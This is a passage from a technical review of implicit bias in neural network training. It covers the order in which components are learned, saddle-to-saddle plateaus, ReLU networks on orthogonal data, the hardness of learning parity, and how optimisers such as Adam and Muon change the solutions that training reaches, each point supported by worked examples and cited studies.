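If the two weights start equal, they stay equal. Let u = ab be the size of the component in the network. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), and since a = b this is

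du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because the error s − u is small. In between, u rises steeply. Integrating gives the time it takes to grow from u₀ to u:

t = (1/2s) ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

At half the final size, u = s/2, this becomes (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). Suppose the data contain one component of strength 4 and one of strength 1, both starting at 0.001. The strong one reaches half its final size at ln(3999)/8, or about 1.04 time units, and the weak one at ln(999)/2, or about 3.45.

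| Time | Strong component (final size 4) | Weak component (final size 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 1.708 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 3.998 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.000 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4.000 | 0.957 | 0.001 |

If training stops at time 2, the network has learned the strong component almost perfectly but only 5% of the weak one. The loss has fallen by about 95%, but on inputs that match the weak component's pattern, the network outputs 0.05 when the target is 1. Stopping then is an improvement if the weak component is noise, but if it is a real regularity, the network has mostly missed it.

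The order comes from multiplying weights together. Without a hidden layer, each component follows du/dt = s − u, so from zero both would reach half their size at the same time, ln 2 or about 0.69, although the two models can express the same functions. Smaller starting weights also spread the stages further apart. From 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the two half-way times are 1.90 and 6.91. (The order also depends on the optimiser: Muon, which evens out the speeds of different directions in a weight matrix, learns in a different one.)

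Given enough time and enough hidden units, this network learns every component, so the order doesn't affect where it ends. The order matters when the data don't fully determine the answer. In the 10 × 10 table of the previous section, one component was enough to match all 60 known entries. A network that builds up one component at a time reaches that fit first, and then no error remains to make it add a second. A narrow hidden layer has a similar effect. Saxe and colleagues point out that if the layer has room for only k components, the single stable endpoint contains the k strongest.

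The exact solution requires starting weights that line up with the components, but Saxe and colleagues found that it closely matched simulations that started from small random weights. A tanh network followed similar curves when trained on 32 items whose features came from a branching tree, although they warn that this similarity probably depends on the task.

### Plateaus near simpler solutions

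Around time 2, the network in the table is close to a state where the strong component is fully learned and the weak one is exactly zero. The gradient in that state is zero because the strong component has no error left and the gradient of each weight in the weak component is multiplied by the other weight, which is zero. This state is a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Here, the loss falls if both weights of the weak component increase together. The network starts near the saddle where all weights are zero, moves close to the one where only the strong component is learned, stays there for a while, and then moves away. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

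In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend this account to convolutional and attention-based networks. They measure simplicity by the number of units a solution needs, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head.

The argument starts from a small network whose gradient is zero. Adding a unit with zero weights, or copying an existing unit and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies, produces a larger network that computes the same function and still has zero gradient. So the best solutions of small networks also exist in larger ones, usually as saddles. There are also paths between them on which a large network behaves like a small one. For example, two units with identical weights stay identical, so together they can compute only what one unit could.

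A network with random starting weights is never exactly on such a path, and it stays close to one only if some of its small weights grow much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues distinguished two causes of this uneven growth.

In linear networks the cause is the data, because every unit grows fastest along the strongest component, as in the example above. In linear self-attention (attention without its usual normalisation step), the units switch on one after another because their starting weights differ. Growth there resembles dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t), so a small head start becomes a large one. If two units start at 0.01 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second has reached only 0.083. Under exponential growth at a common rate, the second would be at 0.9 by the time the first reached 1.

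The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations with three components:

| | Linear network (plateaus from the data) | Linear self-attention (plateaus from the starting weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding more units | Hardly changes the plateaus | Shortens them, because the largest starting values lie closer together |
| Making all components equally strong | Removes every plateau except the first | Shortens them but does not remove them |
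| Weights along the way | All units share a few directions | A few units are large and the rest stay near zero |

A linear network should therefore go through the same stages at similar times with different seeds, but in linear self-attention the seed affects which unit grows first and how long each pause lasts.

The results on zero-gradient points and narrow paths also cover deep networks, but the analysis of growth speeds covers only two-layer networks of these two kinds. Two-layer tanh networks probably do not go from saddle to saddle in general. Their units line up early, as the previous section described, but as the weights grow, tanh becomes noticeably nonlinear and the units drift apart again. Networks that start with large random weights usually skip the stages too. But if the starting weights are large and all units already share a few directions, the loss drops quickly at first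 and the plateaus come later. A fast initial drop therefore doesn't prove that a network is in the lazy regime.

### ReLU networks on inputs at right angles

A ReLU unit learns only from the examples that activate it, which makes the order of learning harder to analyse. The first complete results assume that all training inputs are at right angles to each other.

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer and tiny, balanced starting weights. At first the network's output is almost zero, so the error on each example is about equal to that example's answer. Each unit turns towards a sum of the inputs on which it is active, weighted by their answers. Turning is quick compared with growing, which takes time proportional to ln(1/λ), where λ is the scale of the starting weights. The units therefore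 settle into their directions while they are still tiny, in a phase known as early alignment.

Next, the units that have positive output weights and are active on every positive example grow together and fit all the positive answers. Training pauses near a saddle, and then the corresponding group of negative units fits the negative answers. The order reverses if the negative answers are larger overall. Boursier and colleagues proved that as λ shrinks to zero, the final weights approach the fit with the smallest norm, and that this fit is equivalent to a network with just two hidden units.

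In an example with 60 units and two data points, the loss stayed flat for about 5,000 steps, fell, and then stayed flat again until about step 11,000. A straight line would have passed through both points, but the network learned a curve with two kinks, which has a smaller norm than the line.

The proof assumes that some positive unit starts out active on all the positive examples, and some negative unit on all the negative ones. This is necessary because a unit that starts inactive on an example stays inactive on it when the inputs are at right angles, as in the two-input example of the previous section. A random unit is active on each example with probability ½. With ten positive examples, the chance that a given unit is active on all of them and has a positive output weight is 1 in 2,048. With twenty, it is 1 in about two million. The network's width must therefore grow exponentially with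 the number of examples.

Networks that fit the same training data can differ in norm and in their outputs on new inputs. In one example, four inputs, x₁ to x₄, all have length 1 and target output 1. A network needs a squared norm of 4 to fit them with a single unit, about 5.7 with two units that fit two inputs each, and 8 with four units that fit one each. On the new input x₁ − x₂, the single unit outputs 0 and the four separate units together output 1. With two units, the output depends on whether x₁ and x₂ share a unit.

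Fitting the data requires far fewer units than reaching the smallest norm. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, proved that a network with 4 ln(n/ε) units fits n examples with probability at least 1 − ε. For 100 examples and a probability of 99%, that is 37 units. The network fits the data if each example starts with at least one active unit whose output weight has the right sign. The result holds for slightly correlated inputs and any scale of starting weights, provided each unit's output weight is at least as large as its incoming weights. It does not establish which fit the network reaches.

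Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, showed that at moderate width, training almost never reaches the solution with the smallest norm. The probability of reaching it is at most m·2^(−n*), where m is the number of units and n* is the number of positive or negative examples, whichever is greater. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples and 1,000 units, this is less than one in a trillion. Neither smaller starting weights nor weak weight decay helps, because neither can activate a unit on an example where that unit started inactive. The assumption of the 2022 proof that fails here is that suitable units exist at the start.

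In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) described where such networks end up instead. They proved that as the starting weights shrink to zero, training approaches a process in which units fit the examples one group at a time. A tiny unit grows at a rate set by the unfitted examples that it can help fit, so units that can help fit many examples tend to grow large first. When a unit grows large enough, it fits all of its examples and the loss drops suddenly. Those examples then stop contributing to the growth of the other units, which turn towards the remaining examples and keep growing from the size they have already reached. This repeats until the network fits every example. In a network with six units and 64 examples, the drops came at the times that Town and colleagues had calculated from the starting weights without training the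 network.

Each new unit fits about half of the remaining examples of its sign, which keeps the norm under control. If all answers are 1 and each unit takes exactly half of what remains, ½ of the squared norm is

√(n/2) + √(n/4) + √(n/8) + … ≈ 2.4√n

where the minimum is √n. For answers of ±1, Town and colleagues proved that the squared norm is at most five times the minimum, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. So the network misses the simplest fit, but not by much. The starting weights decide which examples end up sharing a unit, however, so different seeds can give different functions. In an exponentially wide network with vanishing starting weights, all seeds lead to the same one.

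When inputs are correlated, early alignment can steer a network of any width away from the smallest-norm solution. Boursier and colleagues (2025) constructed a case where the inputs cluster around particular directions and a linear rule gives the answers. When the starting weights are small, every active unit turns in the same direction, and the network ends up equivalent to a single unit. A network with two directions would have a smaller norm, but the units have already lined up by the time the fit is good, and weak weight decay does not separate them. In simulations with five inputs and 100 units, smaller starting weights led to simpler solutions, with fewer distinct directions, but these had larger norms.

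### Accuracy that rises, falls and recovers

The stages described so far show up in the loss, but classification accuracy can follow a different course. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained networks from tiny starting weights and found that accuracy often rose early, dropped sharply, and recovered only much later. Accuracy rose while the loss had barely changed, and it reached its low point at about the time the loss began to fall noticeably.

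Their explanation for two-layer linear networks builds on the exponential growth of components. In a wide network with independent random weights, the products ab average out to almost zero at the start. A component of strength s then grows in proportion to sinh(2st), as long as the weights remain tiny. For small t this is close to 2st, so components of strength 4 and 1 first appear in the correct ratio, 4 to 1. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, and scaling all the scores equally doesn't change that choice, so a network with nearly zero output can already classify as well as the finished one. At t = 1, the ratio is sinh(8)/sinh(2), or about 411 to 1. The network now relies almost entirely on the strong component and misclassifies whatever depends on the weak one. Accuracy recovers when the weak component catches up.

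Gusev and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for a network that has to learn a table assigning each of p symbols a random answer out of p possible ones. The strength of a component is the square root of the number of symbols that share its answer, so answers that occur once are the slowest to learn. In the limit where p and the width grow together and the starting weights shrink to zero, training accuracy first approaches 100%, then falls towards 0, and returns to 100% if the network is wide enough. Here the average prediction over many random starts stays correct throughout, but in any one network, random fluctuations grow along with the strong components and drown out the weak ones.

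If every symbol has a different answer, all the strengths are equal, and a two-layer network's accuracy never falls. On MNIST, a linear model without hidden layers showed no drop either, but linear networks with two or three layers did show one. Accuracy also dropped in ReLU networks on MNIST, in all five seeds, and in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where training and test accuracy fell together. There is no proof for these non-linear networks. In a ReLU network, Gusev and colleagues found that fewer hidden units contributed at the low point and that the predictions covered fewer classes, which fits the same explanation. Larger starting weights weakened or removed the drop.

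The finding complicates early stopping because two networks with almost the same loss can classify very differently, depending on whether training stopped before or during the drop. Some narrow networks trained on random tables were more accurate early on than after much longer training.

### A solution that gradient descent finds too slowly

In all these examples, a network that skips or delays learning something still fits the data fairly soon. The order of learning can also prevent a small network from finding a solution in practice, even when the network could represent it.

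Suppose that each input consists of d numbers, all randomly +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of four of them:

z₁z₂z₃z₄

This is a parity function: the answer is +1 if an even number of the four are −1, and −1 otherwise. The learner doesn't know which four matter. Four ReLU units are enough to represent the function. If S = z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ and r is the ReLU, then

1 − r(S + 4) + 2r(S + 2) − 2r(S) + 2r(S − 2)

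gives the right answer for all five possible values of S. The data are not scarce either. For d = 100 there are 3,921,225 ways to choose four inputs, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 30 examples almost always leave only the right one.

But gradient descent relies on the gradient to show which weights to increase, and for a parity this signal is extremely weak. Someone who knows only three of the four numbers can do no better than guess the answer. The useful part of the gradient for the weight on z₁ is proportional to the product of the weights on z₂, z₃ and z₄. These start at about 1/√d each, so the signal is about d^(−3/2), while the noise from a single example is about 1. Averaging N examples reduces the noise to about 1/√N, so detecting the signal takes on the order of d³ examples, or about a million for d = 100.

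Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, contrast the parity with a staircase function:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

This function is much easier to learn than the parity alone, even though it uses the same four inputs and contains the parity as its last term. The first term gives a direct signal for z₁. Once the weight on z₁ is large, the second term gives a clear signal for z₂, and each later input becomes easy to learn in the same way.

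Abbe and colleagues turned this into a general measure. Write the target as a sum of products, and put the products in an order that introduces new inputs as gradually as possible. The leap complexity is the largest number of new inputs that any one step then requires. The parity has leap 4 because all four inputs arrive at once, and the staircase has leap 1. They conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at each step needs on the order of d^(leap − 1) steps, and never fewer than about d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

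| Target | Leap | Examples needed with fixed features | SGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | d⁴ | d³ |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | d⁴ | d |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | d⁴ | d |

Methods with fixed features, including networks in the lazy regime, gain nothing from the intermediate terms, because only a network whose features change can use one step to make the next easier to learn.

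To test the conjecture, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 units with plain SGD on 100 inputs. The target was a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. Each product contained the one before, so the later products added 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. The test error fell in stages. The network learned the single input after roughly d steps, the next two products after roughly d³, and the last after roughly d⁴.

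The full conjecture remains unproved. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for a restricted set of targets and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their proof covers a two-layer network whose layers are trained one after the other, with the weights kept within bounds. Earlier work had shown that the staircase takes about d steps and that the parity takes more. The difficulty extends beyond neural networks, since any method that learns only from noisy averages of the answer multiplied by functions of the input needs on the order of d^leap such averages for targets like these.

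The 2024 forum post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* illustrates the same idea with a landscape containing two craters whose floors look identical. One is isolated and the other lies at the end of a long valley, so far more starting points drain into the second. The post argues that the structures found in trained networks are overwhelmingly those that can form through small steps that each lower the loss. If so, the shape of the loss around a solution is a poor guide to how often training reaches it. The post gives no measurements of basin sizes in real networks, but the parity is a clear case of a solution without a valley, since finding three of the four inputs is no better than finding none.

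Abbe and colleagues' network was trained on a new example at every step, so it could not memorise. On a fixed training set, a wide network can fit the parity's answers without identifying the four inputs that determine them, just as the Inception network fitted random labels. The gradient is then zero, and the network keeps a solution that fails on new inputs unless something such as weight decay keeps changing the weights. In that case, the network can begin to generalise long after it has fitted the training set.

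## How do different optimisers change the solution?

Nearly all the results so far concern gradient descent, often with steps so small that training follows a smooth path. In practice, people take larger steps on random mini-batches and usually train large networks with other optimisers, such as Adam or Muon. These choices affect how fast a network learns and can change which of the possible fits it reaches.

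### Four update rules

Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2015) keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Muon (Jordan et al., 2024) treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It accumulates recent gradients in a matrix M, takes the singular value decomposition M = ASBᵀ, and replaces the non-zero singular values in S with 1.

| Optimiser | Change to the weights in one step |
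|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −η∇L, using all the examples |
| SGD | −η∇L_B, using only the mini-batch B |
| Adam | −η m/(√v + ε), separately for each weight, with a tiny constant ε |
| Muon | −η ABᵀ, for each weight matrix |

Without their running averages, all these rules take the step that should lower the loss most among steps of a given size. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that they differ in how they measure size. Gradient descent and SGD use ordinary length. Adam uses the largest change to any single weight, so it moves every weight by about the same amount. Muon measures a change to a weight matrix by the most it can stretch any input, so it moves equally along every component of the gradient.

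In the two-weight model from the start of the report, the gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent from zero ends at (0.8, 0.4). Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradient, which cancels the factor of 2. Both weights therefore change by the same amount at every step, and training ends at (0.667, 0.667). On the new input (0, 1), Adam's solution predicts 0.667 and gradient descent's predicts 0.4. Muon reaches the same solution as gradient descent because a matrix with a single row has only one component.

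### Finite steps and mini-batch noise

In a short time η, gradient flow moves the weights by about −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The second term appears because the gradient changes along the way. A single step of gradient descent leaves it out. To second order in η, the step therefore matches gradient flow on a different loss:

L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

The gradient of the added term is ½ηH∇L, which cancels the missing part. Finite steps therefore act like a penalty on steep regions, and the penalty grows with the step size. For SGD that goes through the data in random order, the penalty is instead the average of ‖∇L_B‖² over the mini-batches, which is larger where the mini-batch gradients point in different directions. Both penalties are zero at every interpolating solution, so they don't favour one exact fit over another, but they affect which solution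 training reaches by changing its path.

The approximation fails for large steps. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, so gradient descent can settle there only if λ is below 2/η. This limit is stricter for larger steps, and it can rule out some exact fits but not others. For example, suppose the diagonal linear network of the earlier section, with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², is trained on a single example with input (2, 1) and answer 2. At the fit (1, 0) the largest curvature is at least 16, while at (0, 2) it can be as low as 8. With a step size of 0.2, the limit is 10, so gradient descent can settle at (0, 2) but not at (1, 0). In this case the flatter fit has the larger norm.

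In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this limit in networks that forecast how much share prices fluctuate. They trained a network with SGD, then continued with a step size ten times smaller. The largest curvature rose from about 29 to 85, and the training loss kept falling. In a control run with the old step size, the curvature did not change. If the weights had been jittering around a fixed minimum, smaller steps would have reduced the jitter without changing the curvature. Some of the other networks responded weakly or not at all. This measure of curvature is also less informative for Adam and Muon, which rescale the gradient.

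### Noise as a smaller starting scale

In the diagonal linear network, one can follow the effect of each step exactly. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss in βᵢ, a step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ. Their product therefore changes by a factor of

(1 − 2ηgᵢ)(1 + 2ηgᵢ) = 1 − 4η²gᵢ²

Under gradient flow, the product uᵢvᵢ keeps its starting value α². Since βᵢ = 2uᵢvᵢ sinh(ln(uᵢ/vᵢ)), this product takes the place of α² in the formula for the solution. Every finite step shrinks the product, as if the network had started from smaller weights.

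Whether this favours sparse solutions depends on which coefficients shrink most. With α = 1 and a step size of 0.02, the first step of gradient descent on the example above shrinks the product by 2.6% for a and by 0.6% for b. The coefficient with the larger gradient ends up with the smaller effective start, so the solution relies on it slightly less. Mini-batches spread the shrinkage more evenly. Each batch produces gradients for many coefficients, including some whose average gradient is close to zero, and the squared gradients add up even when the gradients cancel out.

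In 2021, Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion used a continuous-time model of SGD on two-layer diagonal networks to prove that SGD's noise leads to the solution that gradient flow would reach from a smaller starting scale. The longer the loss stays high, the smaller this effective scale becomes, so slower training strengthens the preference for sparse solutions.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) extended the analysis of finite steps to any number of layers in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*. If the steps are small enough, both gradient descent and SGD converge to the fit that gradient flow would reach from shifted starting weights, and the shift is at most proportional to the step size. They warn that the shift is largest for the coefficients that training changes most. These are the ones a sparse solution needs, so the effect does not directly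 promote sparsity.

The shift may also matter little in practice. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut generated 20 examples with 100 inputs each, only three of which affected the answer. They calculated a bound on how far the solution's ℓ₁ norm, weighted to account for the shift, could exceed the smallest possible value. The bound depended strongly on the starting scale and hardly at all on the step size.

For ordinary networks, the main evidence against a special role for noise comes from *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping and colleagues, 2022). They removed mini-batch noise by training image networks on the whole CIFAR-10 training set at every step. With the usual settings, accuracy was far below that of SGD. They matched SGD's test accuracy by training for longer, limiting the size of the gradients and adding an explicit penalty on gradient norms, modelled on the one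 that SGD applies implicitly. The noise is therefore replaceable on this task, but the experiment also suggests that it acts as a regulariser, since a penalty of the same form could take its place.

### Why Adam depends on the choice of axes

Suppose we train a different pair of weights instead of a and b: p, the position of the point (a, b) along the direction (2, 1), and q, its position at right angles to that direction. The model can still express the same functions, and it starts from the same one. But only p affects the output on the training example, so Adam changes only p and ends at (a, b) = (0.8, 0.4) instead of (0.667, 0.667). Gradient descent ends at (0.8, 0.4) with either pair of weights.

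Singh studied a similar choice of axes inside networks that multiply two weight matrices, W = UVᵀ. If Q is a rotation, replacing U by UQ and V by VQ leaves the product unchanged:

(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ

The gradients for U and V also rotate by Q. Each step of gradient descent from the rotated start is therefore a rotated copy of the original step, and the product W matches the original run throughout training. Adam breaks this correspondence because it rescales every entry separately. On its first step, it turns a gradient of (3, 4) into a step in the direction (1, 1). After a rotation that turns the same gradient into (5, 0), Adam steps in the direction (1, 0), which rotates back to the direction (3, 4) rather than (1, 1).

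Singh gives a test for rules that use only the current gradient matrix G. Such a rule respects rotations exactly when its step has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is a matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. Rotating G to GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged, since (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ. Gradient descent has this form, and so does Muon without momentum, whose step is (GGᵀ)^(−1/2)G. Rules that apply the same non-linear function to each entry of G do not.

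The attention layers of a Transformer have this symmetry too, because their scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product. Singh trained pairs of small Transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two models in each pair started out computing the same function and saw the same data, but one had rotated attention weights. Under gradient descent with momentum, they kept computing the same function up to rounding error. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end the products of their attention matrices differed by 56%. The two models still had almost equal accuracy on held-out sums.

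This affects how much the seed matters. Starting weights that differ only by such a rotation lead to the same function under gradient descent with a fixed batch order, but can lead to different ones under Adam. This adds a source of spread to the learned distribution.

### Nine optimisers on one matrix

To see whether the distinction affects generalisation, Singh compared nine optimisers on a task with a known answer. The target was a 40 × 40 matrix built from three components. The training data were 462 random weighted sums of its 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fitted them. The model was a product of two full 40 × 40 factors with tiny starting weights and no added regularisation. All nine optimisers reached a training loss below 10⁻⁷.

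The table gives averages over three seeds. The error is the solution's distance from the true matrix, divided by the size of the true matrix. The effective rank is roughly the number of components in the solution.

| Optimiser | Respects rotations? | Error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam (one shared scale for all weights) | Yes | 0.20 | 5.4 |
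| Shampoo (rescales whole matrices) | Yes | 0.29 | 7.0 |
| Lion | No | 0.42 | 10.6 |
| Signum (uses only the sign of the momentum) | No | 0.45 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.53 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.54 | 10.7 |
| Adam | No | 0.57 | 14.4 |

The two groups don't overlap, even when single runs are compared. But the rotation explains only part of the gap. Singh built a version of Adam that shares one scale across each row of a factor, which restores the symmetry but still gives different rows different step sizes. Its error was 0.46, so it closed about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. The rest comes from the uneven step sizes. Gradient descent from small starting weights fits strong components first (see the previous section). Adam enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, so weak components grow early too.

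Two optimisers also did not fit the pattern in further tests. With twice as many steps, signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly at every larger size, although it does not respect rotations. Shampoo does respect them, but with fixed settings it did worse than Adam at four of five larger sizes. So the symmetry determines whether an optimiser's result can depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, but not how good the solution is.

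### Muon learns components together

Muon's perfect score is surprising because Muon, unlike gradient descent, does not learn strong components first. In the linear networks of the previous section, each component is a product of two weights. Muon sets all the strengths in the gradient to 1, so the weights of every unfinished component grow at the same constant rate. The square root of a component's size therefore grows linearly until the component is complete.

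The two components from the previous section have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at 0.001. If the weights grow by 1 per unit of time under Muon, the weak component is complete first, at time 0.97, and the strong one at 1.97, without the long plateaus of gradient descent.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested what this means for generalisation. In one experiment, they added a bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit. A network could then classify the training images by the digit's shape, the pixel, or both. On test images where the two disagreed, the network trained with SGD followed the shape more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. When they made the pixel brighter, this result reversed. The pixel was now the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first, while Muon still learned the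 shape alongside it.

Learning everything together can also prevent a network from finding structure that its tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources, connected through one hidden layer. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, but the rule from numbers to answers was always the same. They trained the network on 14 of the 49 input-output pairings. With SGD, the network also gave correct answers for the other 35, and its hidden layer used about four components, as many as the rule needs. With a simplified Muon without momentum, the network fitted the 14 pairings just as well but failed on the others, and its hidden layer used many more components.

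The same contrast appeared in a two-layer Transformer trained with the full version of Muon. The network had to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it could not count in steps of −2. Changing the order of the training data did not help with Muon, but forcing the weights to learn in a certain order did, which suggests that the simultaneous learning caused the failure.

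Muon did so well on Singh's matrix because the target consisted of exactly three components, so there were no weak ones to learn by mistake. When Singh added many weak components, Muon still had a lower error than gradient descent while they made up less than about 4% of the target's squared size. Above that, gradient descent had the lower error. The result also depended on the step size. At two smaller step sizes, Muon still fitted the data, but its error was 0.75 and 0.92.

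### Equal error, different functions

In these experiments, the difference between optimisers shows up in test error, but optimisers can also differ in ways that test error doesn't show. Cortesi and colleagues trained four types of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast the daily volatility of shares in the S&P 500 index. They tuned the settings separately for each combination of network and optimiser, trained each combination 13 times, and tested the results on 564,795 new observations. In 59 of 66 comparisons between combinations, there was no statistically significant difference in average error.

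The researchers then retrained the networks from matched starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, so that any difference came from the optimiser and its settings. In 11 of 12 comparisons, switching optimisers changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times more than repeating the run with either optimiser. The exception was the Transformer, for which switching from Adam to Muon changed the predictions no more than a new seed did. The predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, while the error sizes differed by less than 0.7% of it.

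The difference can matter to someone who uses the forecasts. Two of the networks gave portfolios with almost the same return relative to risk before trading costs, but one portfolio required replacing 16.3% of its holdings per day and the other 10.5%.

Volatility is very noisy, so many functions can predict it with similar error. A simple linear model had a lower error than any of the networks. Cortesi and colleagues also tuned weight decay separately for each optimiser, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the update rule.

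### Equal outputs, different internals

Two networks can even give the same output for every input that anyone checks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) studied small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the software produced random variations of the networks behind them. Nobody set a target in advance, and pictures such as a skull and a butterfly emerged over many rounds of selection. The researchers then used SGD to train networks with the same architecture to reproduce these pictures.

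The copies produced nearly the same images as the originals, but their hidden units were different. In the original Picbreeder skull network, units corresponded to recognisable parts and symmetries of the picture, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the copy, the units showed irregular patterns, and changing a weight usually distorted the whole image.

Comparing outputs would miss all of this. The learned distribution is over functions, so the two skulls would count as the same outcome there too. The internal difference matters once someone changes the weights, for instance by further training, because the same small change then gives the two networks different functions.

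The experiment does not show that SGD causes irregular internals in general. The Picbreeder networks passed through many simpler pictures on the way to the skull, while SGD had the finished picture as its target from the start. The two procedures therefore differed in their goals and histories as well as in how they changed the weights. The evidence also comes from only a handful of very small networks.

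### Should optimisers be designed for the solutions they favour?

Researchers mostly judge optimisers by speed. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should also design optimisers to produce solutions with particular properties. The architecture determines which functions a network can express, and the optimiser restricts which of those functions training can reach. Researchers can change the optimiser even when the architecture is already fixed, as when adapting a large pretrained model.

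Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less about the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, a variant of Adam, and their hidden layers had a lower effective rank. They suggest that Shampoo accounts for how changes to different weights interact, and so avoids unnecessary weight changes that use up the network's capacity. In Singh's matrix task, however, Shampoo's solutions had a higher effective rank than those of gradient descent.

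Their second example is an optimiser for sparse networks. It multiplies the gradient of each weight θ by a power of the weight's size, |θ|^c with c > 0. Weights near zero then hardly move, so training relies on the ones that are already large. The method is somewhat slower, but afterwards one can delete many of the small weights with little loss of accuracy.

This rule is closely related to the diagonal linear network. If a coefficient is β = u², gradient flow on u changes it at the rate

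dβ/dt = 2u · (−2gu) = −4βg

An ordinary linear model whose gradients are multiplied by 4β would learn in exactly the same way. One can therefore build the same preference into either the architecture or the optimiser. Pascanu and colleagues treat this as an objection to their own position, since changing the architecture might achieve whatever a new optimiser can. They answer that some preferences are easier to build into one than into the other. The equivalence also makes it harder to divide the credit for generalisation between architecture and optimiser, because the division depends partly on how one chooses to write down the model.

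Another objection is that many apparent differences between optimisers come from tuning. Adam's formula makes this plausible. If ε is much larger than √v, the step is close to −(η/ε)m, which is gradient descent with momentum. Someone who tuned all of Adam's settings could therefore always do about as well as with momentum.

Singh trained networks to fill in missing values in satellite and aerial images with many colour bands. On one image, gradient descent had a 42% lower error than Adam when he chose the step sizes by training loss. When he chose them from a wider range by error on the missing values, Adam was about 3% ahead. Which optimiser appears to generalise better can thus depend on the rule for choosing the step size.

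Differences between the solutions are harder to dismiss. In the 40 × 40 matrix task, Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 as the step size varied by a factor of 100. On the images, Singh compared solutions at the same training loss. As the step size shrank, scalar-Adam's solution approached that of gradient descent, but Adam's stopped getting closer while it was still hundreds to thousands of times further away than a second gradient descent run with another step size. Cortesi and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately and still found that they learned different functions. However, Singh kept ε at 10⁻⁸ in the matrix task, so that result applies to Adam as people normally run it, not to every update rule that its settings can produce.

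## How long do the starting weights keep their influence during training?

In the two-weight model f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + b·x₂, gradient descent on the single example never changes a − 2b, so the starting weights still affect the final weights no matter how long training lasts. Weight decay would shrink a − 2b by a fixed fraction at every step and eventually remove it. In larger networks, too, how long the influence lasts depends on the training procedure, and it differs between features of the starting weights.

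### Twenty-five starting scales

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied the simplest feature of the starting weights, their overall size. They trained ResNet-9, an image network with about 6.6 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the random starting weights by a scale σ, using 25 values from 0.1 to 2.5, where 1 is an ordinary setting. Combining these scales with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds gave 6,250 networks. Every run lasted 300 epochs, without data augmentation and with an initial step size of 0.001, which is low for SGD. From each run they kept the network from the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out images.

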